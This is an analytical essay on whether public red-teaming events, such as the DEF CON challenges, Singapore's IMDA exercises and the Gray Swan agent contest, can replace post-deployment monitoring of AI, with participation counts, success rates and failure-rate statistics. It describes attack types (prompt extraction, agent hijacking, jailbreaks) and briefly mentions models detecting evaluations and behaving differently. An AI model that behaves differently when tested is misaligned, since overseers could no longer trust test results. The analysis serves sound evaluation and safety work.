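# Can One-Off Public Red-Teaming Exercises Replace Continuous Monitoring of Deployed AI?

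## What are public exercises and continuous monitoring, and what would it take for one to replace the other?

Red teaming means trying to make a system fail or misbehave in order to find its flaws. The name comes from the US military, which in the 1960s had a "red team" play the Soviet Union against a "blue team" playing the United States. Computer security specialists adopted the practice, and AI companies now apply it to chatbots and other systems that generate text or images. A tester might try to talk a chatbot into giving bomb-making instructions or revealing a stranger's private data.

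A public exercise is a fixed-length red-teaming event open to outsiders, such as a contest at a conference or a national challenge. Most last days or weeks, and each participant gets far less time. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) reviewed six red-teaming efforts and found that crowds of testers spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, while two of the efforts lasted six or seven months before release.

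Post-deployment monitoring is the continuing collection and review of evidence about a system after release. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST based on three workshops and 87 papers, counts any type of measurement as monitoring once a system is in at least partial working operation. Continuous monitoring can therefore consist of periodic checks, such as a weekly test, though the workshops left open how often to run them. It differs from a public exercise in having no end date.

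### Who can watch a system after release

Monitoring has three strands: usage monitoring, incident tracking and repeated testing. They need different kinds of access, so different people can do them.

Usage monitoring is analysis of how people use a system and how it responds, done by the provider or someone the provider gives access to. One example is Anthropic's tool Clio. According to *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025), Clio sorts a batch of chat transcripts into clusters of similar conversations, and Anthropic's model Claude then labels the clusters. This is meant to find kinds of use that nobody had thought to look for. Outsiders cannot do this without the transcripts, and even the provider sees only some of the use. Many businesses build applications on another company's model, and the model's developer does not know what happens inside those applications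 unless the businesses monitor them and report back. Rao and colleagues list this gap among the main obstacles to monitoring. If a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, people can run copies on machines the developer cannot observe.

Incident tracking means collecting records of events in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm, or nearly did. Laws and databases differ on exactly which events count as incidents. Anyone can contribute, including users, journalists and hospitals. An incident database compiles these events from news, submissions or mandatory reports. The public can search the AI Incident Database and the monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organization. Pharmacovigilance, an older equivalent in medicine, is the detection, assessment and prevention of harms from medicines, chiefly after approval. It relies on spontaneous reports, which patients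 and clinicians submit unprompted when they suspect harm. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) presents such reporting systems, when run by governments and also covering near misses, as a model for AI. Public databases can reveal events that a provider never sees. But according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), they do not remove the need for providers to monitor their own systems.

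Repeated testing means putting the same questions or attacks to the live system again and again and comparing the answers. It is the closest of the three strands to a public exercise because anyone with an account can do it. But outsiders see only the system's outputs. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which testing based only on outputs detected fewer risks than testing with deeper access. The provider can look inside the model and knows which version it is testing, while outsiders often have to guess the version.

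### What a deployed product consists of

A chatbot is made of several parts, including the model. The provider can change any of them without renaming the product, so the chatbot people use may differ from the one that was tested.

| Part | What it does | A change that leaves the name alone |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The numbers, set by training, that determine how the model turns an input into an output | The provider trains the model further and swaps in the new weights |
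| System prompt | Standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message | Someone rewrites a sentence on how to handle medical questions |
| Filters | Separate programs (often called classifiers) that block or flag messages on the way in or out | Engineers make a filter stricter, or looser after complaints |
| Tools | Things the model can operate, such as web search, a code runner or an email account | The provider adds web browsing to a chatbot that had none |
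| Memory | Notes from a user's earlier conversations that the system feeds into later ones | The notes grow with use, so that each user has a slightly different product |
| Serving software | The programs that run the model on the provider's computers and decide which model answers which request | The provider sends simple questions to a cheaper model |

A silent update is a change that the provider makes to the model, its instructions or its serving software without telling users or renaming the product. Some providers also sell a pinned version, which is a dated copy of a model that they promise not to change. Pinning helps a lot, but pinning the weights does not stop another business from changing the system prompt or tools it has added to the model.

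Behavioral drift is a change over time in how a system responds to the same inputs. It is hard to detect because most of these systems can refuse a prompt and then comply with it a minute later, with no update in between. To tell drift from chance, a tester has to repeat the prompt many times before and after the suspected change. In a public exercise, one successful attack is enough to show that the system can fail in that way, but a system that refuses once may still comply on another attempt.

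### How public exercises came to stand for accountability

The event that made public red teaming a matter of policy took place in August 2023 at DEF CON 31, a large hacker conference in Las Vegas. The Biden administration had announced it that May in the White House's fact sheet *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New Actions to Promote Responsible AI Innovation* (2023). Seven companies, among them OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft, agreed to let thousands of people test their models. The stated reason was independence. Evaluation needed testers who worked neither for the government nor for the developers, and the public would learn something about the models while the companies got a chance to fix them. (What the event found is a matter for later.)

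Although there had been only one event, officials presented it as a step toward continuous testing rather than a one-time cure. Alan Mislove, of the White House science office, wrote afterward that it had helped create norms for "continuous, external red-teaming", which he said would be a key method for making AI companies more transparent and accountable.

Two months later President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Feffer and colleagues counted eight mentions of red teaming in it. The order defined the practice as structured testing to find flaws, "often in a controlled environment and in collaboration with developers of AI", which fits a company's hired specialists better than volunteers at a conference. Developers of the most powerful models had to tell the government about their training plans, their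 protection of model weights and their red-team results. The order's opening principles also mention "post-deployment performance monitoring", but these developers did not have to hand over usage records or reports of harm.

President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, January 20, 2025, as he later notified Congress in *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). His administration still wanted outsiders to attack AI systems, and its *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) called on several agencies to organize an "AI hackathon initiative" in which academics would test systems for security vulnerabilities and other weaknesses. Companies have also continued red teaming. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) describes developers who cite it as proof of public responsibility and regulators who rely on it to prevent harm, while the public knows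 very little about how the work is done. A red-teaming event takes the place of monitoring when a company or agency points to the event it held and nobody asks what it did afterward. Hardly anybody argues explicitly that a weekend of red teaming makes monitoring unnecessary.

### Four tests of substitution

For a public exercise to replace monitoring it would have to do monitoring's work, and four questions break that work down.

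*Does the exercise find the same failures?* People at a red-teaming event are trying to make the model fail, while most users are trying to complete ordinary tasks. Rao and colleagues list invented facts, flattery of the user's beliefs and security exploits among the problems that have appeared after release. Of these, only the exploits need an attacker. Some models can also detect that they are being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness, and may then behave differently. Conversely, a determined tester can find a flaw that no user has yet encountered, and usage records will not show it until someone does. A long list of findings is therefore weak evidence that an exercise can replace monitoring, unless the list includes many of the failures that monitoring would have caught.

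*Does it find them soon enough to limit harm?* An exercise before release can find a flaw before it hurts anyone. Monitoring can find one only once the system is in use, and incident tracking often only after someone has been harmed. But if a new method of attack starts to spread in March, an exercise held in January won't help, and someone has to notice the attacks as they happen. A flaw also keeps doing damage until the provider fixes it, which may take months if the finding sits in an unpublished data set.

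*Does it show how often they happen?* To calculate a failure rate, you divide the number of failures by the amount of use. Suppose that participants make 5,000 attempts and 300 succeed. The success rate is 6 percent for people who are trying hard, on tasks that the organizers chose. Nobody can work out the rate for ordinary conversations from that figure without knowing how often ordinary users do anything similar. Monitoring doesn't automatically pass this test either. Without an estimate of use, a more harmful system looks the same as a more popular one in a list of incidents, a problem that *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) aims to fix. The provider has a record of use in its logs, which most outsiders lack.

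Strictly, a test result applies only to the weights, prompt, filters and tools that were running during the test. How long it remains a fair guide depends on how much the provider changes and whether the changes affect the behavior in question. Last month's findings still apply if the app gets a new typeface, but a new email tool might make them nearly useless, because the system can now do things that nobody could have tested.

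It is fairest to compare an exercise with monitoring as companies practice it, which is often poor. Rao and colleagues found immature methods and a lack of standards, and participants in their workshops complained of high costs and weak incentives to report anything. An exercise could therefore fall short of the ideal on all four tests and still be better than what a particular company does. The answer can also differ between systems. A one-off exercise could replace monitoring much more easily for a model that stays on one version, has no tools and does one narrow job than for an assistant that reads its user's email and changes every few weeks.

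### Three positions

Supporters of public exercises point out that a company monitoring its own product decides what counts as a violation, how hard to search and what to publish. One participant in the NIST workshops asked how anyone could trust internal compliance monitoring when there were so many compliance failures. Hiring auditors does not fully solve this. Ziosi and colleagues report that in many supposedly external audits, the developer picked and paid the auditor, and could sometimes block the release of bad results. A public event lets in people whom the company did not choose, and they may notice harms that its staff would not think to look for. Supporters therefore argue that two days of outside scrutiny can be more valuable than a year of logs that no outsider will read.

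Outsiders may still have little say in public exercises. *Experimental Publics* distinguishes feedback that a developer merely uses from feedback through which people deliberate about how a system ought to behave. In *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025) draw on 26 interviews and observation at three public events to ask whether the public at such events is "an object being secured, or a resource being used". The argument that public exercises provide independent scrutiny is weaker if the organizers write the challenges and the companies alone decide what to fix. It would also be weaker if the law gave outside researchers access to company records, since much of the appeal of public events is that outsiders can see little else.

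Others hold that exercises and monitoring are complements. Rao and colleagues, for example, want repeated testing after release in addition to evaluation before it, with each informing the other. An exercise might reveal a way past a filter, and the provider could then search its logs to see whether customers are using it. Or the provider might find a cluster of odd conversations about medication in its logs and recruit pharmacists for the next exercise. *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, likewise treats red teaming as fundamental to understanding AI systems, whatever happens to policy. It's hard to object to any of this in principle, but budgets are a problem. A public event brings publicity, while a monitoring team is mostly an expense, so a company that endorses both may fund only one properly.

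Feffer and colleagues take the harshest view, writing that offering red teaming as a cure for every possible risk verges on "security theater", meaning measures that reassure people without making them much safer. Across the six cases and 104 research papers they reviewed, they found no agreement on what red teaming is, who should do it or what should be disclosed afterward. Testers found problematic behavior in all six cases, but none of these findings led to a decision not to release the model. Feffer and colleagues often could not tell whether the developer had fixed the problems. Crowds with limited time also tended to test whatever was easiest to break, which can leave the harder risks untested.

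The sample is small, with six cases drawn from public reports, mostly by companies. Only one was a public event, so the sample is better evidence about red teaming in general than about public exercises. The criticism is also narrower than the phrase suggests. Feffer and colleagues direct it at the claims made for red teaming, and they recommend that developers keep doing it alongside other evaluations, because in all six cases it exposed harmful behavior that more systematic methods seemed to have missed.

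## What have public exercises found, and what became of the findings?

Whenever organizers of public exercises have published results, they have reported failures, often thousands of them, but said much less about repairs. If a company wants to replace monitoring with such an exercise, the repairs matter as much as the failures, because the point of finding a flaw in a deployed product is to act on it.

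### Three rounds at DEF CON

The 2023 event at DEF CON lasted two and a half days. According to the organizers' press release on Business Wire, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, participants each had 50 minutes to complete as many of the 21 challenges as they could. In each challenge, participants tried to make a model fail in a specified way, such as getting arithmetic wrong, inventing a landmark or revealing a credit card number it had instructions to hide. The eight models came from Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI. Participants who thought they had succeeded submitted the conversation for grading.

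The organizers' early slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, report that 2,244 participants exchanged 164,208 messages with the models in 17,469 conversations. Participants submitted 6,384 conversations, and graders accepted 2,702. The slides give the acceptance rate as 45.39 percent, but 2,702 out of 6,384 is 42.3 percent, and they don't explain the difference. The printed figure would be right for about 5,950 submissions, so perhaps the organizers left out some ungraded ones. The final transparency report, published in April 2024, gives the same number of successes but uses a different base. Axios' *Hackers force AI chatbots to break their own rules* (2024) gives the success rate as 15.5 percent of all conversations, which matches the counts. The event's success rate is therefore 42 percent if you count only the attempts that participants believed had worked, and 15.5 percent if you count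 every conversation.

The rates for individual tasks use the narrower base. Citing the final report, ITPro Today reported that graders accepted 76 percent of submissions for faulty math and 61 percent for false geography. They accepted more than half for extracting the credit card number or gaining administrator rights on a fictitious company's network, and 45 percent for legal misinformation. The hardest tasks were getting a model to excuse human rights violations (20 percent) and to call one group of people less valuable than another (24 percent). These rates are roughly what you would expect if developers had put most of their safety training into offensive content and much less into accuracy.

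Contestants also did well without trickery. Questions based on a mistaken assumption often got answers that built on it. One person asked how the world economy was affected by Qatar being the biggest iron producer, which it isn't, and the chatbot wrote about Qatar's large reserves of high-quality ore. Rumman Chowdhury, whose nonprofit Humane Intelligence co-organized the event, concluded that companies should perhaps worry less about elaborate tricks and more about chatbots confirming users' false beliefs. This is probably the most useful finding from the 2023 event, because ordinary users often make such mistakes.

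AI Village, the group of hackers and data scientists that hosted the contest, was less impressed. Its organizers later wrote in *Generative Red Team 3* that the 2023 format "did not lead to the discovery of unknown flaws". That's a serious criticism in computer security, where a finding counts if nobody knew of the flaw before.

The format changed in 2024. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes how 495 people spent two days testing one model, OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI. A second model, WildGuard, screened messages for harmful content. Participants had to show that the pair fell short of its model card, a document in which a developer states what a model is for and how well it performs. One claim was that the model would refuse at least 95 percent of toxic questions about members of minority groups. A single bad answer does not contradict that claim,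 so participants had to show that their inputs were statistically likely to produce bad outputs. CSET (2024) noted that this requirement was stricter than in 2023.

Participants filed 200 flaw reports. A panel that included staff from the model's developer and a partner safety organization judged whether each flaw was important, was supported by the evidence and contradicted the model card. The panel sent most reports back at the first stage, most often because the participant had shown one example of a known problem when the panel wanted a systematic failure. To keep participants motivated, it introduced $50 prizes for interesting single examples alongside $500 prizes for systematic ones. Participants then submitted so many jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model past its safeguards, that the panel stopped paying $50 for them at the end of the first day. In all, it paid out $7,400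 of a $10,000 prize pool.

While processing the reports, the panel also found that the event's software connected WildGuard to OLMo more permissively than expected. When WildGuard flagged a request, the software prompted OLMo again with added instructions to refuse, although returning a fixed refusal would have been safer. Some participants were therefore finding flaws in how the organizers had connected the two models, and they had no way of knowing it.

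AI Village also concluded that the tests behind the model card could themselves be faulty and give false assurance. For 2025 it planned a third round in which participants would attack those tests, with bounties for anyone who could show that an evaluation (a set of inputs and the code that checks the outputs) was incomplete or wrong. Its page describes this design but gives no results. Sven Cattell, who leads AI Village, had by then said that "public red teaming an AI model is not possible", in remarks that Slashdot's *Hackers Call Current AI Security Testing 'Bullshit'* reproduced. His reason was that the documentation of what models are supposed to do is fragmented and the evaluations in it are inadequate. He kept organizing public events, so the remark is best read as a complaint that developers don't document intended behavior clearly enough for outsiders to show that a model has departed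 from it.

### Exercises with government backing

In September and October 2024, Humane Intelligence ran an online contest for NIST as part of a pilot called Assessing the Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak et al., 2025) reports that 457 people enrolled in the contest, which was open to any adult living in the United States. Participants tried to make three language models fail at everyday tasks by giving harmful food advice while planning meals, making factual errors or nonsensical plans for a trip, or revealing the plots of films and TV shows. These tasks are closer to what people use chatbots for than most of what happens at a hacker conference.

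The organizers then drew on the 30 best scorers for an in-person event that October at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning in information security. Two teams attacked products that four owners had submitted, including a text-to-video generator and software that answers questions about documents. They also had to judge whether NIST's list of generative AI risks was a useful guide for red teaming. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* reports that around 40 researchers found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards in two days. If that count is right, a few dozen selected people found new ways around safeguards, which AI Village thought 2,244 people had failed to do the year before.

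Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) has held two exercises in Asian languages. In the first, in November and December 2024, over 350 participants in nine countries tested four models for stereotypes in English and regional languages, according to Singapore AISI's *IMDA's AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025). The exercise was meant to fill a gap noted in the University of Tokyo's *Event Report* (2024), which describes existing red-teaming efforts as "mostly Western-focused".

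The second exercise, in January 2026, tested for data leakage. IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026) covers more than 80 testers from institutes in 14 countries, who had three hours to extract hidden text from seven simulated applications. Each application came in an English version and a version in the tester's regional language. IMDA sorted the attacks into four types. For one type, 52.5 percent of attempts succeeded in the regional languages and 21.6 percent in English. Success rates were also higher in the regional languages for two other types (58.9 against 48.2 percent, and 47.3 against 46.3), but lower for the fourth (26.3 against 37.6). IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), an earlier summary, describes one participant who needed more than an hour and 58 techniques to extract data from an application in English, but got it from the same application in Khmer with the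 first simple question.

The percentages partly measure how hard the organizers made the puzzles, since they deliberately built weaknesses into the applications and one had no meaningful safeguards. Testers who solved a puzzle in one language could also apply what they learned to the other. But the two versions of each application shared a design, and a gap of 31 percentage points is hard to explain by practice alone.

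The biggest contest by number of attempts took place online between March 8 and April 6, 2025. The security company Gray Swan ran it, and the UK AI Security Institute was the main sponsor. Participants tried to make 22 language models produce 44 harmful behaviors, such as revealing confidential data or taking an action that the model's instructions forbade. The models were set up as agents, so they could take actions with tools, often simulated, as well as answer questions. Gray Swan (2025) counted 1.8 million attempts and about 62,000 successes, or 3.4 percent. Every model failed many times, at rates ranging from 1.47 percent of chats for a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 6.49 percent for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

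A later Gray Swan contest had a similar outcome. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from CAISI, a US government center for AI standards, describes more than 250,000 attempts by over 400 people to hijack agents through material the agents read. At least one attack succeeded against each of the 13 models. Success rates differed sharply between models, and the more capable models were not uniformly safer.

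### The case for public exercises

The best argument for these events is that they can expose, for a few hundred dollars, a failure that might cost somebody their savings in real use. When a participant tricks an agent into misusing a simulated tool, nobody's files get deleted. Monitoring can catch such failures only once they occur in real use, while in the Gray Swan contest thousands of people searched for them at once.

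Outsiders also bring knowledge that a developer's staff may lack. People don't need security expertise to notice that a chatbot has insulted their region or religion, but the exercise has to include someone from that background. The Khmer case shows how much a developer could miss by testing in English. A developer could also find such problems by monitoring conversations with Khmer-speaking users, if it had enough of them and employed someone who could read Khmer. For a language with few users, an invited team may well be quicker.

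Public exercises also provide evidence from sources other than the company. At DEF CON in 2024, the event's software recorded every prompt and output, so neither side could select only the examples that suited it. In the Gray Swan contest, the UK institute handled the appeals. Outsiders can see from the resulting table that one company's model failed about four times as often as another's under the same rules. Few companies, especially those with poor results, would publish that comparison themselves.

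Finally, the data remain useful after the event. The 2023 organizers released their conversations to researchers as a data set for testing later models. Kennedy and colleagues report that Singapore's 2024 exercise supplied data for building new benchmarks. CAISI reports that some attacks from the later Gray Swan contest worked across many models and scenarios, and that attacks that succeeded against more robust models were especially likely to work on less robust ones. A developer could use data like these to check a new model in an afternoon.

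All this makes a good case for holding public exercises, but its strength in practice depends on who took part, what they were told to look for, and whether anyone acted on the results.

### Who took part

The 2023 organizers made an effort to reach beyond the usual hackers. They brought 220 community college students and other sponsored participants from 18 states, as well as more than 60 residents of Greenwood, a historically Black district of Tulsa. Singh and colleagues interviewed some of the participants and found that people valued the experience. A student they call Amari argued that the more people get in front of a system, "the safer it is going to get". Another student, Zuri, worried that the companies only appeared to be consulting communities and were "just harvesting data". A participant in a later event in Greenwood thought that many people in the room were beginners and that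 the event gave them too much at once. These views can all be true, since an event can teach people a lot about chatbots without finding much that the developer didn't know.

The other exercises drew on narrower groups. Most participants at DEF CON in 2024 were hackers, and most of their reports were about getting past safeguards. They paid less attention to harmless-looking answers that contradicted the model card. McGregor and colleagues suspect that the panel coped with the workload partly because the participants had similar backgrounds. A broader crowd would have required judges with many more kinds of expertise. Even with this group, the judges could not easily grade text in languages such as Japanese or Korean, so on the second day the organizers required reports in English. That rule was reasonable for a small panel with two days to work, but it excluded the kind of finding that Singapore's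 exercises exist to collect.

The 2026 exercise in Singapore was by invitation, with each partner institute nominating five people, so it only just counts as public. The Gray Swan contest was open to anyone and attracted thousands, but a few experts did much of the damage. Its ten leading contestants account for about 8,950 distinct successes, roughly one in seven of the total. Open entry helped the organizers find those people. It did not make the results representative of the public, and none of these exercises drew a random sample of users. (What that means for failure rates in everyday use is the subject of the next section.)

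### How instructions shape the findings

Some of the 21 topics at DEF CON in 2023 received very little attention, despite the event's size. Participants held 2,350 conversations about the hidden credit card number, but only 275 about false information on citizens' rights, which could affect how someone votes or files taxes. They held 191 about overcorrection, in which a model treats a question about a minority group differently from the same question about a majority group. Some tasks take more tries than others, so the counts are only a rough guide to interest.

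A list of topics can also limit what participants test. An AI practitioner whom Singh and colleagues call Paras found lists helpful for checking known risks, but observed that people fall back on them even when the organizers encourage them to look elsewhere. He said "they end up reproducing examples" from the categories they were given. Other practitioners preferred open instructions for that reason. With open instructions, however, everyone may test the same few topics and leave gaps that nobody notices.

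In November 2026, Feffer, Qian and colleagues tried to measure this in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*. They first reviewed 228 past exercises and methods, 38 of them manual and the rest automated, and found 13 ways in which the instructions and surrounding rules varied. They then took the instructions from five real exercises with human testers, including ones from Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute, and had a language model rewrite them for three kinds of harm (physical, psychological and harm to a person's autonomy). For each kind they wrote a vague, a more specific and a very specific version, which gave 45 sets of instructions. An AI attacker produced 100 attacks from each set and tried them on five models. Of the 22,500 attempts, 20,812 yielded usable data. Another model judged whether each attack had succeeded.

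Attacks succeeded 21.7 percent of the time when the instructions included worked examples and 14.4 percent when they didn't. The success rate was 15.1 percent when the instructions defined the harm and 18.7 percent when they left it undefined. Vague instructions had the highest overall success rate (18.3 percent), followed by very specific ones (17.3) and moderately specific ones (16.1), though the pattern depended on the kind of harm. For physical harm, the success rate fell as instructions became more specific. For psychological harm, the most specific instructions had the highest rate of all.

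Changing the kind of harm participants were assigned typically changed their odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, compared with about 1.31 for changing the model they attacked. So if two contests report different success rates, the difference could come from the instructions nearly as easily as from the models. Feffer and colleagues conclude that an exercise "cannot certify the absence of harms it never prescribed", and that nobody can interpret a success rate without knowing the instructions behind it.

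There are good reasons to treat the exact numbers with caution. The attackers were language models, which are very sensitive to wording, and people might ignore much of what an organizer tells them. The evidence on examples and definitions is weaker than the evidence on kinds of harm, because the researchers did not vary examples and definitions independently. They compared exercises that had examples with exercises that didn't, and with only five exercises, some other difference could explain the results. The measured instruction features and the choice of model together explained only about a tenth of the variation in outcomes. The researchers also say that simulations are no substitute for studies with people. But a person given 21 topics and 50 minutes is under at least as much pressure to stick to the assignment as a language model is, and what Paras saw among human testers is consistent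 with the simulation results.

This affects whether an exercise can replace monitoring, because organizers have to decide in advance what to ask for. If they don't think of a harm, participants may still find it by chance, but the scoring will give them little reason to look for it. The 2024 contest partly avoided this problem by letting participants challenge anything on the model card, but within a day the panel's prizes had changed what people submitted.

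### What happened to the findings

None of these exercises has a public record that lists the findings, shows which of them the developer fixed and gives the result of a retest. The information available to the public varies from one event to the next.

| Exercise | What the organizers made public | What is public about fixes |
|---|---|---|
| DEF CON 2023 | A report and a data set that does not identify the developer behind each answer | No account by finding or by developer |
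| DEF CON 2024 | A paper, and the model card before and after the event | Changes to the model card, with fixes to the models left for later versions |
| ARIA pilot, 2024 | A description of the design | No account |
| CAMLIS, 2024 | A description of the design, but not the participants' report | No account |
| Singapore, 2024 | An evaluation report | Use of the data for new benchmarks |
| Gray Swan and UK AI Security Institute, 2025 | Success rates for 22 models, seven of them unnamed | Sponsoring developers received the attack data, with no account of what they changed |
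| Singapore, 2026 | A full report with success rates | General advice to developers, since the applications were simulations |

The 2024 event at DEF CON has the best record. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a research fellow at CSET, won the prize for the best single submission with 20 prompts showing that OLMo would give legal advice and describe laws that did not exist. During the event, the panel added a warning to the model card that the model might accidentally give professional advice and was no replacement for a qualified professional. McGregor and colleagues also published the full set of changes to the card.

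The warning was added to OLMo's model card, but OLMo itself went on giving legal advice, so the warning helps only people who read model cards. McGregor and colleagues expect it to make such harm much less likely among responsible users, but they did not measure that. Shea-Blymyer, the winner, got the idea for the submission from a story about a lawyer who had used ChatGPT for legal research, and McGregor and colleagues link the finding to two entries in the AI Incident Database about lawyers who filed invented case law. The flaw was new to OLMo's model card, but the winner knew where to look because somebody had already reported an incident.

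It is almost impossible for outsiders to trace repairs that followed the 2023 exercise. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reprints parts of the final report, including a passage on the difficulties of the analysis, which explains that the data carry no vendor labels. Some companies supplied research models with little safety training, while others supplied complete systems with extra layers of protection. A reader therefore can't tell whether a given failure occurred in a product used by millions of people or in a laboratory model. The report's five authors included people from Google and Cohere, two of the companies under test, and all the partners saw the report before publication. The authors describe their analysis as independent, and it may well have been. The results reached the public almost eight months after the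 event, which is a long delay for reporting flaws in chatbots.

Secrecy at the CAMLIS event went further. One participant confirmed in a blog post, *unofficial publication* (2025), that the testers' report on the vulnerabilities they had found was never published, and hinted that the change of administration in January 2025 was the reason. The Decoder also reported political pressure. Users of the four products cannot find out whether any of the 139 reported weaknesses affected them. Kennedy and colleagues, some of whom helped organize the event, call its results scientifically significant but deferred them to a conference talk.

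Sponsorship can determine who learns the results of a public exercise, as the Gray Swan contest shows. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other developers helped to pay for the contest and received the full set of attacks to use in testing their next models. Sharing attacks with developers is probably the most effective way for a public exercise to lead to repairs, because developers can retrain the models. The public got a table in which seven of the 22 models appear under code names at the developers' request, so customers who use those seven cannot look up how they did.

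Developers may have fixed flaws without publishing a record of it, and some indirect evidence suggests that they do fix known ones. At DEF CON in 2023, contestants tried one widely known trick 580 times and never succeeded, presumably because the developers had already trained their models against it. Companies may also have good reasons not to publish, since a list of unfixed flaws is useful to attackers. The 2024 panel published its changes to the model card but acknowledged that what to disclose, and how soon, remains an open question.

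The testers often don't know either. Singh and colleagues found that organizations rarely told their red-teaming consultants what had come of their work. One consultant, David, had heard that the developer might use the prompts to update its safety filters and perhaps change its content policy, but he never learned whether it did. Another interviewee, Will, called red teaming "kind of a waste of time" where developers have no process for revisiting the findings. Most of these interviews date from 2023, and practice may have improved since then, but the table above shows little evidence of that.

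Fixing the problems that an exercise finds is difficult partly for technical reasons. In ordinary software, a developer can often patch a flaw and check that it is gone. With a language model, training against one set of prompts may leave similar prompts working, and a stricter filter may block legitimate requests. Practitioners told Singh and colleagues that after a finding, the developer should separately measure how widespread the problem is before deciding what to do. Someone has to measure again after any change. The 2026 Singapore report similarly recommends running the same prompt many times, comparing the results, and repeating the process after each revision.

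None of that can be done in a weekend, and the organizers have not used their later events for it. DEF CON moved from a fixed list of challenges to flaw reports and then to attacks on the evaluations. Singapore's exercises moved from stereotypes to data leakage. Each change made sense as an experiment in how to run such an exercise, but it meant that nobody repeated the old tasks on newer versions of the same models. IMDA's *Red Teaming Challenge* (2025) describes the 2024 event as only "the foot in the door" to understanding how harmful outputs differ across the region.

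## How much does one test result say about everyday use?

After a public exercise, a developer has to decide which failures matter, which depends partly on how often ordinary users will encounter each one. One successful attack proves that a flaw exists, but estimating how often it occurs requires a fair sample of real conversations, including those in which nothing went wrong. *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, 2024) includes this distinction among eight lessons from the work of Microsoft's red team: "AI red teaming is not safety benchmarking".

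The distinction matters most when testers find nothing. A company would want to announce that 2,000 people attacked its chatbot for a weekend and never got it to recommend a lethal dose of a drug. We can calculate how strong that evidence of safety would be.

### The rule of three

Suppose testers collect n replies from a model. Each reply has the same chance p of being a failure, and no reply influences another. The chance that one reply is fine is 1 − p, so the chance that all n are fine is (1 − p)^n. A clean run can happen at almost any failure rate, but it becomes unlikely when the rate is high. Statisticians conventionally look for the rate at which a clean run would happen only 5 percent of the time:

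(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. So np is about 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate after n trials without a failure is about 3/n. The bound is 1 percent after 300 such trials and 0.1 percent after 3,000. Bandana Kaur, of the security company APIsec's research lab, traces the rule to Hanley and Lippman-Hand's 1983 medical article "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a laboratory can report this bound without running more tests, since it already has the number of trials.

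The 2023 DEF CON event shows how the rule applies to a large exercise. The slides in *Generative Red Team Challenge* give 164,208 messages for eight models, counting a participant's question and the model's reply as two messages. Only the reply can be a failure, so there were about 10,300 replies to count per model if the organizers spread the messages evenly. If one model had never recommended a lethal dose during the event, the formula would have let the organizers rule out a rate above about 29 per 100,000 replies, but not a rate of 20.

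A rate of 29 per 100,000 sounds tiny, but a popular chatbot gives an enormous number of replies. In August 2025, Newsio's *OpenAI's ChatGPT to hit 700 million weekly users* (2025) put ChatGPT's traffic at more than 3 billion user messages a day. At 29 failures per 100,000 replies, that would be about 870,000 failures every day. The real number of messages is probably higher by now. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026), an OpenAI executive said on November 2, 2026 that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users. If the average user sends as many messages as in 2025, the total is now about 5 billion a day, and the bound would allow roughly 1.5 million daily failures. (The average may have changed. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* reports that people send 50 percent more messages a day six months after signing up, but ChatGPT has also gained a great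 many new users.)

Even if what was then the largest public exercise had found no failures, it could not have ruled out that ChatGPT fails in some particular way a million times a day. This does not mean that ChatGPT does fail that often.

### Contestants are not a sample of users

The Las Vegas event found many failures, but even if it had found none of a particular type, the organizers could not have claimed even that bound. The derivation assumes that the test messages are independent of each other and are a random sample of the use you want to know about, and the messages in Las Vegas met neither assumption.

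Contestants worked on timed, set tasks with a model chosen at random, according to TechRepublic's *DEF CON Generative AI Hacking Challenge Explored Cutting Edge of Security Vulnerabilities*. Some failures are much more common under these conditions than in everyday use, because hardly any customer asks a chatbot for a hidden credit card number. Others are much rarer, because nobody at the event could spend three weeks telling a chatbot about a conspiracy among the neighbors and have it agree a little more each night. The failure rate in everyday use could therefore be lower or higher than the contest rate, and the contest data aren't enough to determine which.

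Kaur makes the general point that a test with no failures puts a bound on the failure rate for the mix of messages tested, but not for the mix in everyday use unless we assume something about how the two are related. Suppose a model fails only in conversations about medication, which make up 1 in 1,000 test messages but 1 in 20 real ones. The real failure rate is then 50 times the rate in the test. If the test had no such messages, its result would put no bound on the real rate.

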